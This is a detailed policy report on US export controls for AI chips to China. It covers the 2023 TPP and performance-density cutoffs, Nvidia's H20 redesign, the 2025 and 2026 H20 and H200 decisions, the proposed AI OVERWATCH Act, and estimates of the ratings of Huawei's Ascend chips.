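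### What officials were trying to do

Officials described the main aims to reporters on October 16, 2023, the day before BIS released the rule. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the changes would significantly slow China's development of next-generation frontier AI and that the government did not want to be "more restrictive than necessary".

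BIS wanted to restrict chips that could train large AI models, including some that the 2022 controls had missed, but the same chip can serve several markets. A cutoff low enough to catch every chip useful for training would also catch many that companies buy for graphics, video or running small models. Raising the cutoff to exempt those chips would let designers build a new training chip just below it.

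BIS dealt with part of the conflict by excluding gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800. It said it did this to keep the new parameters from covering more and more ordinary chips over time. The concern was realistic, since Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4080, a gaming card, would have needed a license as a data-center product. It has a TPP of about 3,120 and a die of 379 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 8.2.

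An official told reporters that the notification tier offered a "streamlined and efficient approach" to chips in the gray zone below the upper cutoffs. Those cutoffs were supposed to leave no room for judgment, and another official said they set "a bright line restriction" on chips that exceeded either one.

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to refine the cutoffs so that they covered only chips that would raise concerns about training large AI systems. In asking this, BIS came close to admitting that the existing cutoffs covered other chips too. It also asked for a more specific definition of chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers. Comments were due by December 18, 2023.

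Raimondo also said on the call that the government planned to update the rules "at least annually". BIS had been less definite in its replies to commenters, saying that it would keep reviewing the controls and might need to reevaluate specified parameters over time. A fixed cutoff needs regular review because the best chips get faster every year. A review could lead officials to raise a cutoff because old technology has become common, or to lower it because a new design has exposed a gap.

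### What Nvidia told its investors

In an October 17 filing with the US securities regulator, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 as products affected by the new export rules. It said the rules also applied to complete systems containing these chips, such as its DGX and HGX computers, and to future products that reached the cutoffs.

Nvidia's list agrees with the calculations above, although it does not separate the chips that needed a full license from the L40 and the RTX 4090, which qualified for the notification procedure. It also leaves out the L4, whose density puts it in the upper category. Nvidia said the list was not complete, so the omission doesn't mean the company thought the L4 was unrestricted.

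A week later the government moved up the effective date for some of these products. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that officials told Nvidia on October 23 that the requirement already applied to its data-center products with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected. The general rule was not due to take effect until November 17, so Nvidia lost more than three weeks when it could have shipped them.

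BIS probably wanted to prevent a rush of last-minute orders. In the same rule, it had defended the short notice it gave in 2022, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The choice of products also shows that the government considered the 4,800 threshold most urgent, since it acted early on chips above it and left the L40, which was in the notification tier, on the original schedule.

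Nvidia told investors on October 17 that it did not expect a meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand around the world was strong. But it warned that the rule could delay new products, prevent it from supporting existing customers and force it to move some operations out of the affected countries. By November 21, Fortune (2023) was reporting that the company expected its sales to China to fall significantly. Both statements could be true, since Nvidia could sell the chips that China no longer received to customers elsewhere.

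### How analysts and industry judged the cutoffs

Most early reactions treated the new cutoffs as very strict. On ChinaTalk's *New Export Controls!*, a podcast recorded just after their release, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called the revision "near perfect" at closing the gaps in the old rule. Another analyst, Doug O'Laughlin, called it smart but "pretty draconian", and thought China could now buy almost none of Nvidia's range except perhaps the "30A series", presumably the A30.

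The table shows slightly milder restrictions. The A30, L40 and A40 were in the notification tier, and the A10 was unrestricted. But none of these chips was a good substitute for an H100. The A10 has about an eighth of the H100's TPP, and a Chinese company could buy the L40 only if the sale passed a BIS review.

O'Laughlin also said that a restriction on memory bandwidth was the main obstacle to designing around the rule, but entry 3A090 contained no such restriction. The speakers admitted they were recording too soon to be sure of their views. The mistake mattered because designers could still add faster memory.

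A week later, Patel and colleagues wrote more specifically in SemiAnalysis about where they thought the rule went too far. They were surprised that it caught the L4, and said the market had not expected it to catch the L40S. Chip suppliers in Taiwan had hoped to ship the L40S to China after the widely expected ban on the A800 and H800.

The L40S shows how a TPP cutoff can overrate a chip. Its TPP is 17 percent higher than the A100's, and Nvidia advertised it as up to 1.7 times as fast as the A100 for training. Patel and colleagues thought that buyers who expected it to perform like an A100 because of its headline speed were fooling themselves. Its memory bandwidth supports their view, since the L40S reads data at 864 gigabytes a second and the 80-gigabyte A100 at about 2,000. BIS had no practical way to treat the L40S differently under a rule based on arithmetic speed.

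They also suggested that the rule might cover the RTX 4080, on one reading of its 8-bit speed, which they gave as 320 trillion operations a second. That seems wrong, because this speed gives a TPP of 2,560 (320 × 8), and even Nvidia's higher figure gives only about 3,120. Both are well below the 4,800 limit for gaming cards.

Patel raised a more basic objection on the podcast to the idea that training is what needs the best chips. He said that OpenAI served GPT-4 to users on H100s and needed about 96 of them working together to run the model at all. He estimated that training GPT-4 took about 20,000 chips and expected Microsoft's Copilot assistant to need hundreds of thousands to serve its users. If he was right, BIS had good reason to care about how well a chip runs finished models. But its stated concern was training, and it chose a measure that reflects a chip's performance in training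 better than its performance in generating text.

CSET observed that the rule covered many more chips than those needed to train frontier models, including fast gaming cards and weaker data-center chips. The CSIS commentary *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* agreed that far more chips would be affected but noted that few companies made them. It also described the gray zone as largely a response to chips like the A800 and H800. Both chips fell into the upper category, so this description can only apply to possible successors.

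Rhodium Group focused more on the cutoffs' message to chip designers, which it summed up as "don't even bother" developing a fast chip for China. AMD had been considering versions of its MI250 and MI300 for the Chinese market, and Rhodium thought the rule had ended those plans. It also warned that a company selling chips in the gray zone faced the risk that BIS would tighten the cutoffs after seeing how the industry responded.

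Industry groups objected mainly to the loss of sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association said that overly broad controls imposed by the United States alone could harm American chip makers without improving security, because foreign customers would look for other suppliers. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that American companies would lose profits they would otherwise spend on research, and that China would try harder to develop its own chips. These arguments apply to strict controls in general and are little help in choosing between specific cutoffs, such as 2,400 and 2,000.

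Patel and colleagues offered one argument that could help set a cutoff. They noted that Huawei's Ascend 910, a Chinese AI chip from 2019, already exceeded what Nvidia could now sell in China, and they expected a successor made in China to do the same. If Chinese companies can make enough chips of a given performance, withholding equivalent American chips achieves less. BIS accepted this principle. It said it wanted to control items that China needed and did not make itself, and it asked for information about Chinese capabilities. But the argument depends on how many chips China can produce, and one good design is weak evidence of that.

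Supporters of strict controls complained about the rule's timing and coverage, but almost nobody in this early debate said the cutoffs were too high. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, said BIS should have noticed the problem with the old rule ten months earlier and warned Nvidia not to spend engineering time on special chips for China. Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips through cloud services.

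As late as 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a paper on possible international agreements about AI chips, judged that the October 2023 definition had covered the relevant products and that widespread smuggling had replaced legal ways around the controls. Large-scale smuggling suggests that buyers badly wanted the restricted chips and could not get equally good ones legally. But Nvidia legally sold the H20 in China until April 2025, so the cutoffs had not stopped it from designing chips to fit under them.

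### The dispute over redesigned chips

By early December 2023, weeks after the new cutoffs, Nvidia had responded by designing three new AI chips for China, according to *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023). Raimondo criticized the company at a defense conference in California on December 2. If a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff in a way that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". She told the chip executives in the audience that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* reports that she also wanted companies to work toward the government's security goal.

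Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working to offer products that complied with them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their 'control'* (2023). The company had a fair point, because officials had presented the upper cutoffs in October as a bright line, and a company that stays below a published limit complies with it. BIS could have chosen a lower cutoff if it thought that a chip with a TPP of 2,300 was dangerous.

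Raimondo's position also makes sense, because BIS cannot predict every design, and a company that expects the government to act again may decide that a special chip is not worth the investment. For that to work, BIS has to act quickly, but it did not restrict the H20 the next day or even the next year. Raimondo said in the same speech that the bureau had a budget of only $200 million, about the cost of a few fighter jets, and needed more money from Congress.

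## How the cutoffs were revised after chips were built to fit under them

Nvidia's three new chips for China were the H20, the L20 and the L2. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on November 9, 2023, that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. The new cutoffs were then 23 days old. Nvidia could move this fast because it used existing dies and switched off some of their arithmetic units. The H20 uses the H100's die, the L20 the L40's and the L2 the L4's.

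| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Closest cutoff | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 239 × 8 = 1,912 | 608 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.7% |
| L2 | 193 × 8 = 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

All three chips could be exported without a license or a notification. The H20's performance density was 9 percent below the cutoff of 3.2. If Nvidia had made the chip 1.4 percent faster, its TPP would have reached 2,400, where the density cutoff drops to 1.6, and each sale would have needed a notification. No density cutoff applied to the L2 because its TPP is below 1,600.

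Nvidia cut its chips' speed by very different amounts to comply. The L2 is only 20 percent slower than the L4, which needs a license, and the L20 is a third slower than the L40. The H20 has 85 percent less arithmetic speed than the H100.

### Why the H20 was good at running models

Nvidia made the H20 slower at arithmetic than the H100 but gave it faster memory. The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the main version of the H100, and its links to other chips run at 900 gigabytes a second, the same as the H100's. Entry 3A090 had no cutoff for memory bandwidth or link speed.

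Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 can do that 57 times a second, and the H100 only 48 times. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20 could produce about 2,100 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. With a single user, nearly all of that arithmetic capacity goes unused.

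The H100 catches up when many people use the model at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. In this example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. The calculation leaves out the data stored for each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory. Including it would favor the H20 when conversations are long. Patel and colleagues put the H20's advantage over the H100 at more than 20 percent for running language models. The H20 was far weaker for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic.

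Chinese companies bought many H20s. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia made a million of them in 2024, and adds about 460,000 for 2025. Together, these chips have the TPP of about 218,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.7 million H100s.

### The H20 decisions of 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send the H20 to China and the other arms-embargoed countries, or to companies based there. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips and the host computer) or a combination of the two. Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

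BIS did not publish the criteria as a rule. They are very probably the ones that now appear in the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill on chip exports. It covers a chip with any of these:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more;
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more;
- a sum of the two of 1,700 or more.

The third cutoff prevents designers from staying just below the other two at once. The H20's interconnect bandwidth is about 1,030 GB/s, including its connection to the host computer, so the chip exceeded the cutoffs because of its memory bandwidth. The L20 and L2 have memory bandwidths of 864 and 300 GB/s and stay below all three cutoffs.

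Designers can fit a chip under a memory bandwidth limit as easily as under a TPP limit. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, would have a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the US limit of 1,400.

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. The administration then assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. The legal basis was doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15 percent of the revenue but had not published a regulation requiring it.

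The arrangement raised very little money. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that China had told its companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the following quarter, and a 15 percent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, partly because officials feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented this in a rule effective January 15, 2026. BIS now reviews applications to send a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot lower it by moving memory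 there.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 5,300 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (a Blackwell chip) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is about 25 percent below both lines, but AMD's MI325X is only 0.4 percent below the first and 8 percent below the second. BIS names both chips as examples, and it probably chose the numbers to let the MI325X through. In 2022, by contrast, it had set the TPP line of 4,800 just under the A100 because it wanted to restrict that chip.

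Permitted and forbidden chips differ less in practice than in TPP. IFP estimates that a Chinese company could match a training cluster of B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, with a cluster of H200s for about 50 percent more money, assuming both calculate in 8 bits. For running models, it finds the two chips nearly equal in memory bandwidth per dollar.

#### What the exporter has to certify

An application that meets the two limits still faces a presumption of denial unless the exporter certifies, with evidence, that it meets these conditions:

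- The exports will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Exports to China and Macau will be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user, and no company on the Entity List, will receive the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer screens its customers and keeps the chips physically secure, and the exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places.
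- A buyer that rents out computing will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone whom the license does not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory will check every shipment.

Read literally, the condition on model weights would bar a company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on H200s without BIS's permission. Alibaba rents out computing and also publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download.

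The supply condition is also hard to meet honestly. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, points out that TSMC makes the H200 with the same process and packaging as the Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had said the company's advanced capacity was about three times short of demand. Nvidia would have to show that chips for China took no supply from American customers already waiting.

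BIS's summary of the rule includes a condition that the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulatory text does not. If the regulatory text governs, Nvidia could launch a new chip with a TPP below 21,000 in the United States first and earn the right to export one for every two it sells there. Half of a first-generation Blackwell would fall within the limits, with a TPP of about 20,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s.

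#### How the 50 percent cap works

BIS describes the cap in its introduction as a share of the product shipped, but the binding text bases it on aggregate TPP. The exporter compares the total TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau with that of the same chips shipped for use in the United States. For a single model with fixed specifications, this gives the same result as counting chips. The difference could matter if one application covers several models, because the exporter might then send more of one and fewer of another.

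The American total includes all sales from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. CNAS starts from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and assumes that 85 percent, or 1.7 million, went to American users. Half of that is 850,000 chips, with an aggregate TPP of about 13.5 billion, more than 400 times that of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents. It would rise to 2.3 million if BIS also approved every older chip below the two thresholds, including the H100.

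A cap on annual sales would have been much tighter, since American buyers had mostly moved on to Blackwell. CNAS also regards the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap.

#### Testing, and the 25 percent tariff

The laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory in its package. It cannot have a financial stake in any party to the sale. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

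Testing also brings the chips into the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the rule covers only exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to import the chips before sending them to China. On January 14, the day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and MI325X. CNAS notes that the tariff may get around the constitutional ban on export taxes, which was a problem for the 15 percent arrangement of 2025.

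Shipments to China from a third country and sales to Chinese companies abroad still face a presumption of denial. Tencent could therefore get an H200 more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Frankfurt.

### How far the H200 is above the older limits

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), writes that the H200 has nine times more processing power than the maximum that US thresholds allow. He doesn't name the threshold in that sentence, but the arithmetic identifies it:

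| TPP cutoff | H200's TPP divided by the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 4,800 | 3.3 |
| 2,400 | 6.6 |
| 1,600 | 9.9 |

IFP must be using a total processing performance (TPP) cutoff of 1,600 when it says that the H200 exceeds the threshold by almost ten times, because no other cutoff fits that ratio. But 1,600 was not the maximum TPP allowed without a license. The H20 could be exported without one at 2,368, and the H200's TPP is more than six times that figure. It is 3.3 times the main license threshold.

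### What reached China

Few H200s reached China in the first half of 2026. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was on the Chinese side. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China let in a limited number in August. Each company's American license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

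Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ended October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, citing Reuters, 2026). The United States had approved ten buyers, and several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for China to let them in.

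If the 600,000 chips were all part of the quarter's sales, they would have cost $4,000 each, but the much slower H20 sold for about $11,500. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sales yet, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Either way, China's own restrictions limited its supply of H200s in late 2026 more than American licensing did.

### How often older computer limits had to rise

BIS's earlier measures for computers are a warning to anyone who wants to set a number and leave it. Composite theoretical performance, which the United States used until 2006, counted millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 a group of countries that included China and Russia had one limit for military buyers and a higher one for civilian buyers. The government raised them five times in two and a half years:

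| Announced | Military limit (MTOPS) | Civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limits rose because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded the limit of 2,000, and Apple advertised it as a supercomputer. Congress had slowed changes with a 1997 law that required the President to notify it and then wait 180 days before raising the level at which exporters had to report sales. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

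The replacement, adjusted peak performance, multiplies a computer's 64-bit speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The first limit, in 2006, was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. It has since risen to 70 trillion, after intermediate limits of 8, 12.5, 16 and 29 trillion.

In 2001, GAO criticized the government for raising the limits on computer exports without properly studying the effect on national security. It also pointed out that a limit on each machine was becoming less effective because buyers could link many smaller computers together. TPP limits have the same weakness, since they apply to each chip and buyers can link many chips together.

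There is reason to expect the 4,800 line to last longer than the old limits on computers did. By 2000, many companies around the world sold computers above those limits, and controlling them achieved little. Far fewer companies can make an AI chip as good as the H200, and most of them are American or depend on factories that the United States can influence. BIS has kept the line at 4,800 since 2022 and has instead loosened its policy on license applications for chips above it.

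### Ways to set a limit

A fixed cutoff is the easiest to apply, and it gets stricter as chips improve. The 4,800 cutoff that BIS chose in 2022 was 30 percent of the H100's TPP at the time and is now 8 percent of Blackwell Ultra's. This suits a government that wants to widen its lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, rejected the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The drawback is that designers can build chips that fall just under a published cutoff, as they did with the H20.

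Setting the limit at a fixed share of the best chip's TPP, such as 30 percent, would keep the relative gap between them constant. Companies could plan for it, and old products would drop out of the controls without a new rule. The January 2026 rule came close to this, since its limit of 21,000 is 35 percent of Blackwell Ultra's TPP. But if the limit moved automatically, any flaw in TPP would also distort the limit. A 30 percent limit would have jumped from 12,000 to 18,000 just because of Blackwell Ultra's faster 4-bit mode.

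Adding a bandwidth test covers the H20's particular strength, its high memory bandwidth, which neither kind of TPP line would catch. How the test combines with TPP matters as much as where the bandwidth line is set. Under the April 2025 letter, high bandwidth alone was enough to require a license. Under the January 2026 rule, a chip must be below both the TPP and bandwidth lines to get the milder treatment, but the bandwidth line is more than four times as high as in the letter. The drawback is that designers have one more specification to work around, though a chip limited in both arithmetic and memory is much less useful than an H20.

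The last option is to let officials decide. They can act against a single chip without waiting for a new rule, and they can consider the buyer and the quantity. But officials took about 17 months to restrict the H20 after Raimondo promised to act "the very next day," and the next administration reversed its own decision within three months. Discretion also exposes reviewers to pressure. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Khawam says the result is that chip restrictions are used as a flexible instrument of trade policy.

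Based on this record, a fixed cutoff with a separate bandwidth trigger and a scheduled review every year or two looks like the best of these choices. The bandwidth trigger would have caught the H20 in 2023, and the reviews would deal with chips that had become ordinary. Officials would still need the power to restrict a chip quickly between reviews, but they should have to publish their criteria when they use it.

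### What Congress would write into law

An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made it US policy to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Khawam reports that the Senate passed it in 2025, but that negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further into the numbers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, and senators from both parties introduced theirs in April. The U.S. Senate bill has two categories of data-center chips:

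| Category | Which chips | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800; or 2,400 with a density of 1.6; or 1,600 with a density of 3.2; or any of the three bandwidth triggers | License, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000; or 1,600 with a density of 21 | BIS must refuse |
| Restricted, if first marketed after January 1, 2026 | Any of the three TPP and density tests for covered chips | BIS must refuse |

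The bill would take its main numbers from BIS's 2023 and 2026 rules. Its density cutoff of 21 is new and would cover half a Blackwell, which would have a density above 23 even on the largest printable die. The H200, at 19.4, falls just below the cutoff. The bill would also exclude CPUs from its own controls.

The date in the last row is meant to prevent another chip like the H20, but a new chip with the H20's TPP and density would still be below every threshold in that row. It would be a covered chip because of its memory bandwidth, so BIS could license its export, while a new chip like the L2 would not be restricted at all. Khawam therefore goes too far in writing that future chips cannot be designed around the rules under this provision.

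Under the same row, a data center graphics card released in 2027 with a TPP of 2,500 and a density of 4 could never go to China, while BIS could still license the H200, which is six times as fast.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate bill, says the bill codifies the controls in the H200 rule. The bill would codify the rule's 21,000 cutoff, but it would also cancel every existing license for covered chips. BIS would have to refuse new licenses until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. For each later license, BIS would have to certify that the sale would not hurt the American lead in total installed processing power.

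BIS could not change the thresholds until 24 months after that strategy. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's chips become about 2.6 times as fast in two years. The delay protects the limits from a president who wants to trade them away, but it also prevents BIS from closing a gap that a chip designer finds in the first month.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the act and two other China measures into the annual defense bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that the measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for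 at least 18 months. The April text set no such period, so lawmakers seem to have changed the terms since. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

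## How to rate Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips on the US scale

Chinese companies that sell their own chips in China do not normally classify them for BIS, and outsiders rarely have all the figures needed to do so. The chips' TPP still matters to US officials, because American law can apply to these chips and officials compare them with Nvidia's when deciding what may be sold to China. Analysts therefore estimate TPP from product pages, technical manuals and die measurements.

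### Why the rating matters

A fast enough Chinese chip may need a US license before a Chinese factory can deliver it to a Chinese customer. This is because of the foreign direct product rules and the presumption about advanced chips that factories must apply.

BIS spelled out the consequences in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on May 13 of that year. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item if they know that it is connected with an export violation. BIS believes that making a Chinese-designed 3A090 chip very probably requires a license at one or more of these points:

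- when the designer sends the design files to the factory;
- when the factory sends the finished chips to the designer or seller;
- when certain companies on the Entity List take part in the transaction.

Without those licenses, the chip probably involves a violation, and anyone who uses it risks fines, loss of export privileges or prison. BIS advises buyers to confirm with their supplier that the licenses exist. It makes an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyze it, even if the analysis destroys it.

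The guidance names three of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D, as examples. For any other Chinese chip, the presumption depends on whether its TPP and performance density reach the cutoffs in 3A090. Those cutoffs include the lower notification tier, so a Chinese chip in that tier is treated the same as a much faster one. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the guidance as applying to non-Americans too. It adds that exceptions such as NAC are not enough, because General Prohibition 10 requires a separate waiver.

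A high TPP alone does not put a chip on the BIS list. The original Ascend 910 from 2019 has a TPP of 5,120, but Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* notes that BIS left it off. Huawei had bought the chip legally from TSMC before US rules cut off the supply.

Ratings also influence what the United States sells. In the debate over Nvidia's H200, IFP calculated that the chip had about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C, China's best. CNAS used TPP to calculate that China's expected production for 2026 was equivalent to 390,000 H200s, less than half of what the January 2026 rule could let Nvidia and AMD export.

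### Rating a chip from incomplete data

1. Find the announced speed, preferably on a product page for hardware that customers can order.
2. Confirm that it is the dense speed. If the maker does not say, calculate it from the hardware. CSET uses 8,704 16-bit operations per core and clock cycle for the 910B. With 20 cores at 1.8 gigahertz, that gives 313 trillion operations a second, the speed Huawei lists for one version. The same check showed CSET that the clock speed in Huawei's documents for that version, 1.65 gigahertz, was probably a mistake.
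3. Match the speed to its bit length. Huawei's Eric Xu gave a speed of 300 quadrillion operations a second for 384 linked 910Cs, without naming a format (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). A list of formats in Tom's Hardware shows that the 910C has no 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point mode, which points to 16 bits, and SemiAnalysis describes the figure as dense 16-bit speed. Each chip therefore does about 781 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 12,500.
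4. Count the logic dies in the package, and check whether the speed is for one die, one package or a whole server.
5. Look for the applicable die area in a teardown.
6. Calculate TPP and density from both the lowest and the highest plausible figures. If no cutoff lies between the results, the chip's category is clear even though its exact rating is not.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

According to CSET, versions of the 910B perform between 280 and 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives them a TPP between 4,480 and 6,400. Tom's Hardware gives the size of the compute die as 21.32 by 31.22 millimeters, or about 666 square millimeters, so the performance density is between 6.7 and 9.6. The slowest version is below the TPP cutoff of 4,800, but its density still puts it in the upper category.

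Huawei's reported speed for the original 910 covered only the matrix units, but its figure for the 910B also includes the vector units, which do other kinds of arithmetic. CSET's breakdown suggests that the vector units supply about 40 of the 910B's 400 trillion operations per second. Leaving them out would lower the fastest version's TPP to 5,760, and even the slowest version would probably stay just above the performance density cutoff of 5.92.

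The 910C joins two dies of about the same size in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on Huawei's 384-chip system, reports that one chip processes 5,655 prompt tokens per second, or 3.76 for each trillion operations per second of peak speed. Dividing 5,655 by 3.76 gives a peak speed of 1,504 trillion 8-bit operations per second and a TPP of 12,032. CSET's method gives the same answer for two dies with 24 cores each at 1.8 gigahertz.

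Analysts who double the TPP of the fastest 910B get 12,800 for the 910C. The lower figure is probably better, because it matches the number of cores the paper describes and fits IFP's comparison with the H200.

Huawei's 950 series has two versions, the 950PR for processing prompts and the 950DT for writing text and training. They use the same compute die but different memory. Xu's 2025 roadmap promised 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and twice that at 4 bits, or a TPP of 8,000. Huawei now lists an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, and its figures work out as follows for each chip:

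| Format | Trillion operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 425 | 6,800 |
| 8-bit | 804 | 6,430 |
| 4-bit | 1,560 | 6,240 |

The highest value counts, so this version's TPP is 6,800, or 15 percent below the roadmap figure. Unlike Blackwell Ultra, the chip gets its highest TPP from its 16-bit mode, probably because the vector units add about 46 trillion operations a second in every mode, while the matrix units double in speed each time the bit length halves.

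Huawei also sells a liquid-cooled cabinet of 64 faster 950DTs, each with a TPP of about 7,775. The fastest version in Huawei's technical documents does 547 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,752. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the 950 has two compute dies of about 400 square millimeters each, which gives densities from 8.5 to 10.9. The package also seems to contain input/output dies. If those dies have non-planar transistors, the true density is lower, but the chip would stay in the upper category because its TPP is above 4,800.

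The 950's TPP is lower than the 910C's, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that Chinese factories are struggling to make advanced chips. The drop comes from the chip's smaller area. Huawei reduced the compute silicon by about 40 percent, from roughly 1,330 to 800 square millimeters, while performance density stayed about the same or rose slightly. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies so that defects would spoil fewer of them. The 950 also has a 4-bit mode, which the 910C lacks, so it can be faster on models that work well at 4 bits.

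### Other Chinese makers

There is less public information about Huawei's competitors. McGuire rates Cambricon's best chip, the Siyuan 590, at 80 percent of the A100's performance. If that refers to peak speed, the chip's TPP is about 4,000. Its category is uncertain because there is no reliable figure for its die area. At that TPP, it belongs in the upper category if its logic occupies less than about 675 square millimeters, and otherwise in the notification tier.

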